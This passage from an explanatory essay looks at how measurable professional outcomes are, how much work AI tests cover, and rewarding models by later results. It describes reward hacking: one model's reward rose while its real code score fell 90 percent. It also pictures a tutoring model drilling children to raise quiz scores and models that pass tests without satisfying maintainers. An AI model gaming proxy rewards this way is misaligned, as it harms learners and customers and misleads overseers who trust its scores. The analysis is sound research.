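| Recruiter: a new employee's work | Medium | Medium | Medium | Managers differ, and nobody sees how the others would have done |
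| Psychotherapist: relief of symptoms | Medium | Medium | Medium | Patients can report it, but some improve without treatment |
| Radiologist: cancers found | High | Long | Low | Most scans show no cancer, and missed ones appear later |
| Structural engineer: a safe building | High | Long | Low | Collapses are rare, so tests and simulations stand in |
| Trial lawyer: a good result for the client | High | Long | Medium | Each case tests one strategy and depends partly on luck |
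| Schoolteacher: a good education | Medium | Long | High | People disagree about what schools are for |
| Criminal judge: a just sentence | Medium | Long | High | Reoffending is on record, but justice is in dispute |
| Historian: a good book | High | Medium | High | The only results are readers' opinions |
| Central banker: a healthy economy | High | Long | High | Recessions are few, and people value jobs and stable prices differently |

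Developers can address the first two properties by using cheaper instruments to reduce cost and archives to let a model learn now from results that took years to arrive. More data can't resolve contestability, because it doesn't determine which of two reasonable standards a model should adopt. Somebody has to choose, but that person need not be an expert, since parents, for example, have as good a claim as teachers to say what schools are for.

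A single rating can't cover all of a profession's tasks. Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists, the skilled and the unskilled, and Kahneman and Klein think most professions are mixed. An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail. A financial analyst may know whether a firm will sell its products but not whether its shares are underpriced. Developers are therefore likely to stop needing experts for some of a profession's tasks long before others.

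### How much work anyone tests

Showing that a model has learned a job requires tests of the work, and most work has few or none. Mercor used a language model to match questions from 29 sets of AI tests to the Department of Labor's list of 18,797 tasks. Only 924 tasks, about 5 percent, had at least five matching questions, and they belonged to 208 of 923 occupations. The tests cover 29 of 36 computing and mathematics occupations, but only 12 of 89 in healthcare practice and nine of 62 in education and libraries. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90 percent of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

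Mercor sells tests, so it benefits if people believe there is a shortage of them. It also left out tests that leading models already do very well on, and it says any incomplete selection will understate coverage. Still, the gap is so large that a longer list would probably leave most work uncovered.

A test of professional work can also rely on expert judgment instead of measuring the work's results. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by people with an average of 14 years' experience. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared unlabeled work by models and professionals. They rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6 percent of the time.

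That figure measures what experts prefer. A sales plan can look excellent to a sales manager and still lose money. The graders also considered style and formatting. Two experts agreed on 71 percent of comparisons, while an automated grader agreed with experts on 66 percent. Each comparison took more than an hour, and every model needed nine comparisons for each of the 220 tasks, or about 2,000 hours of expert time. The tasks also leave out talking to other people and work that relies heavily on tacit knowledge. GDPval is therefore good evidence that models can produce documents professionals like, but because it relies on professionals to grade those documents, it can't show that developers have found a substitute for their judgment.

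### Letting later events settle the reward

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) proposes a way to train on outcomes that take a long time to arrive. A model would write its reasoning as claims with probabilities, such as a 70 percent chance that a court will dismiss a case. A second model, trained only on how earlier claims turned out, would estimate whether the claim is true and supply an immediate reward. Once the court ruled, the training program would score the original claim and correct the second model. If the second model's estimates diverged too far from actual outcomes, training would rely on them less.

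The scoring rule must make honest probabilities score best on average. One such rule is a penalty of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70 percent, stating 70 percent gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while stating 90 percent gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

Reddy and Karmakar also calculate the price of a poor judge. If scores and real quality both follow bell curves, with a correlation of ρ between them, then picking the highest-scoring of N answers gives an average real quality of

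ρ · m(N)

where m(N) is the average of the largest of N random draws, as in the earlier example of a search that exploits a simulator's errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the best of 1,000 answers has a real quality of about 1.62. A perfect check would do as well with only 12 answers. They found that the formula predicts poorly when these assumptions fail, as they did for real language-model judges, but better judges still generally got more out of the same number of answers.

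In an experiment with GRPO, Reddy and Karmakar first trained a model against a fixed reward model. Its rewards kept rising while its real score, from running the code, fell by 90 percent. When they kept retraining the reward model on a 10 percent stream of real results, the final real score was six times as high. Real results also worked better than the same number of judgments from a language model. The alarm for detecting drift failed its first test.

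The experiment supports mixing real results into training, but it used code, which runs in seconds, so it doesn't show that the method works when results take years. Until those results arrive, the second model can learn only from old cases, and its estimates may be no better than an expert's. A model that acts on the people whose future it predicts could also make its own predictions come true, as the typhoid physician did. Reddy and Karmakar's claim that reality can't be gamed, only predicted, is true of a storm but not of these cases. Nor can events settle contestable questions. For example, a ruling shows who won the case, but the client may still regret having sued.

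### Training on what is easy to measure

Developers have a strong incentive to train on whatever they can score now. Suppose a company rewards its tutoring model for children's scores on a quiz the next day. Drilling the children on likely questions would raise their scores but could leave them bored with the subject, and the quiz doesn't measure boredom. Human teachers are also tempted to teach to the test, but a model might make thousands of attempts to find whatever raises the score.

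METR's reviews of AI code are consistent with this risk, because the models had become much better at passing tests than at satisfying maintainers. But the reviews also contain some evidence against it, since the main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the tests don't measure. Developers may have trained for quality by other means, or it may have improved along with general ability, so a neglected part of a job won't always get worse.

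Wei expects AI to become much better at tasks that are easy to verify than at others. This gap could cause trouble even if the model does each task as its developer intended. A company can measure within hours whether a message persuaded someone to buy an investment, but it may take 20 years to learn whether that person should have bought it. Training on results would improve the sales pitch long before it improved the advice, and customers who can't judge the advice themselves would have little protection.

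Expert ratings can fill some of that gap, but they are least reliable where the experts have never had good feedback. Advisers could start recording now what they recommend, how confident they are and what happens to their clients, including those who ignore the advice. In 20 years a model could learn from those records. Today it would have to learn mostly from what advisers believe.
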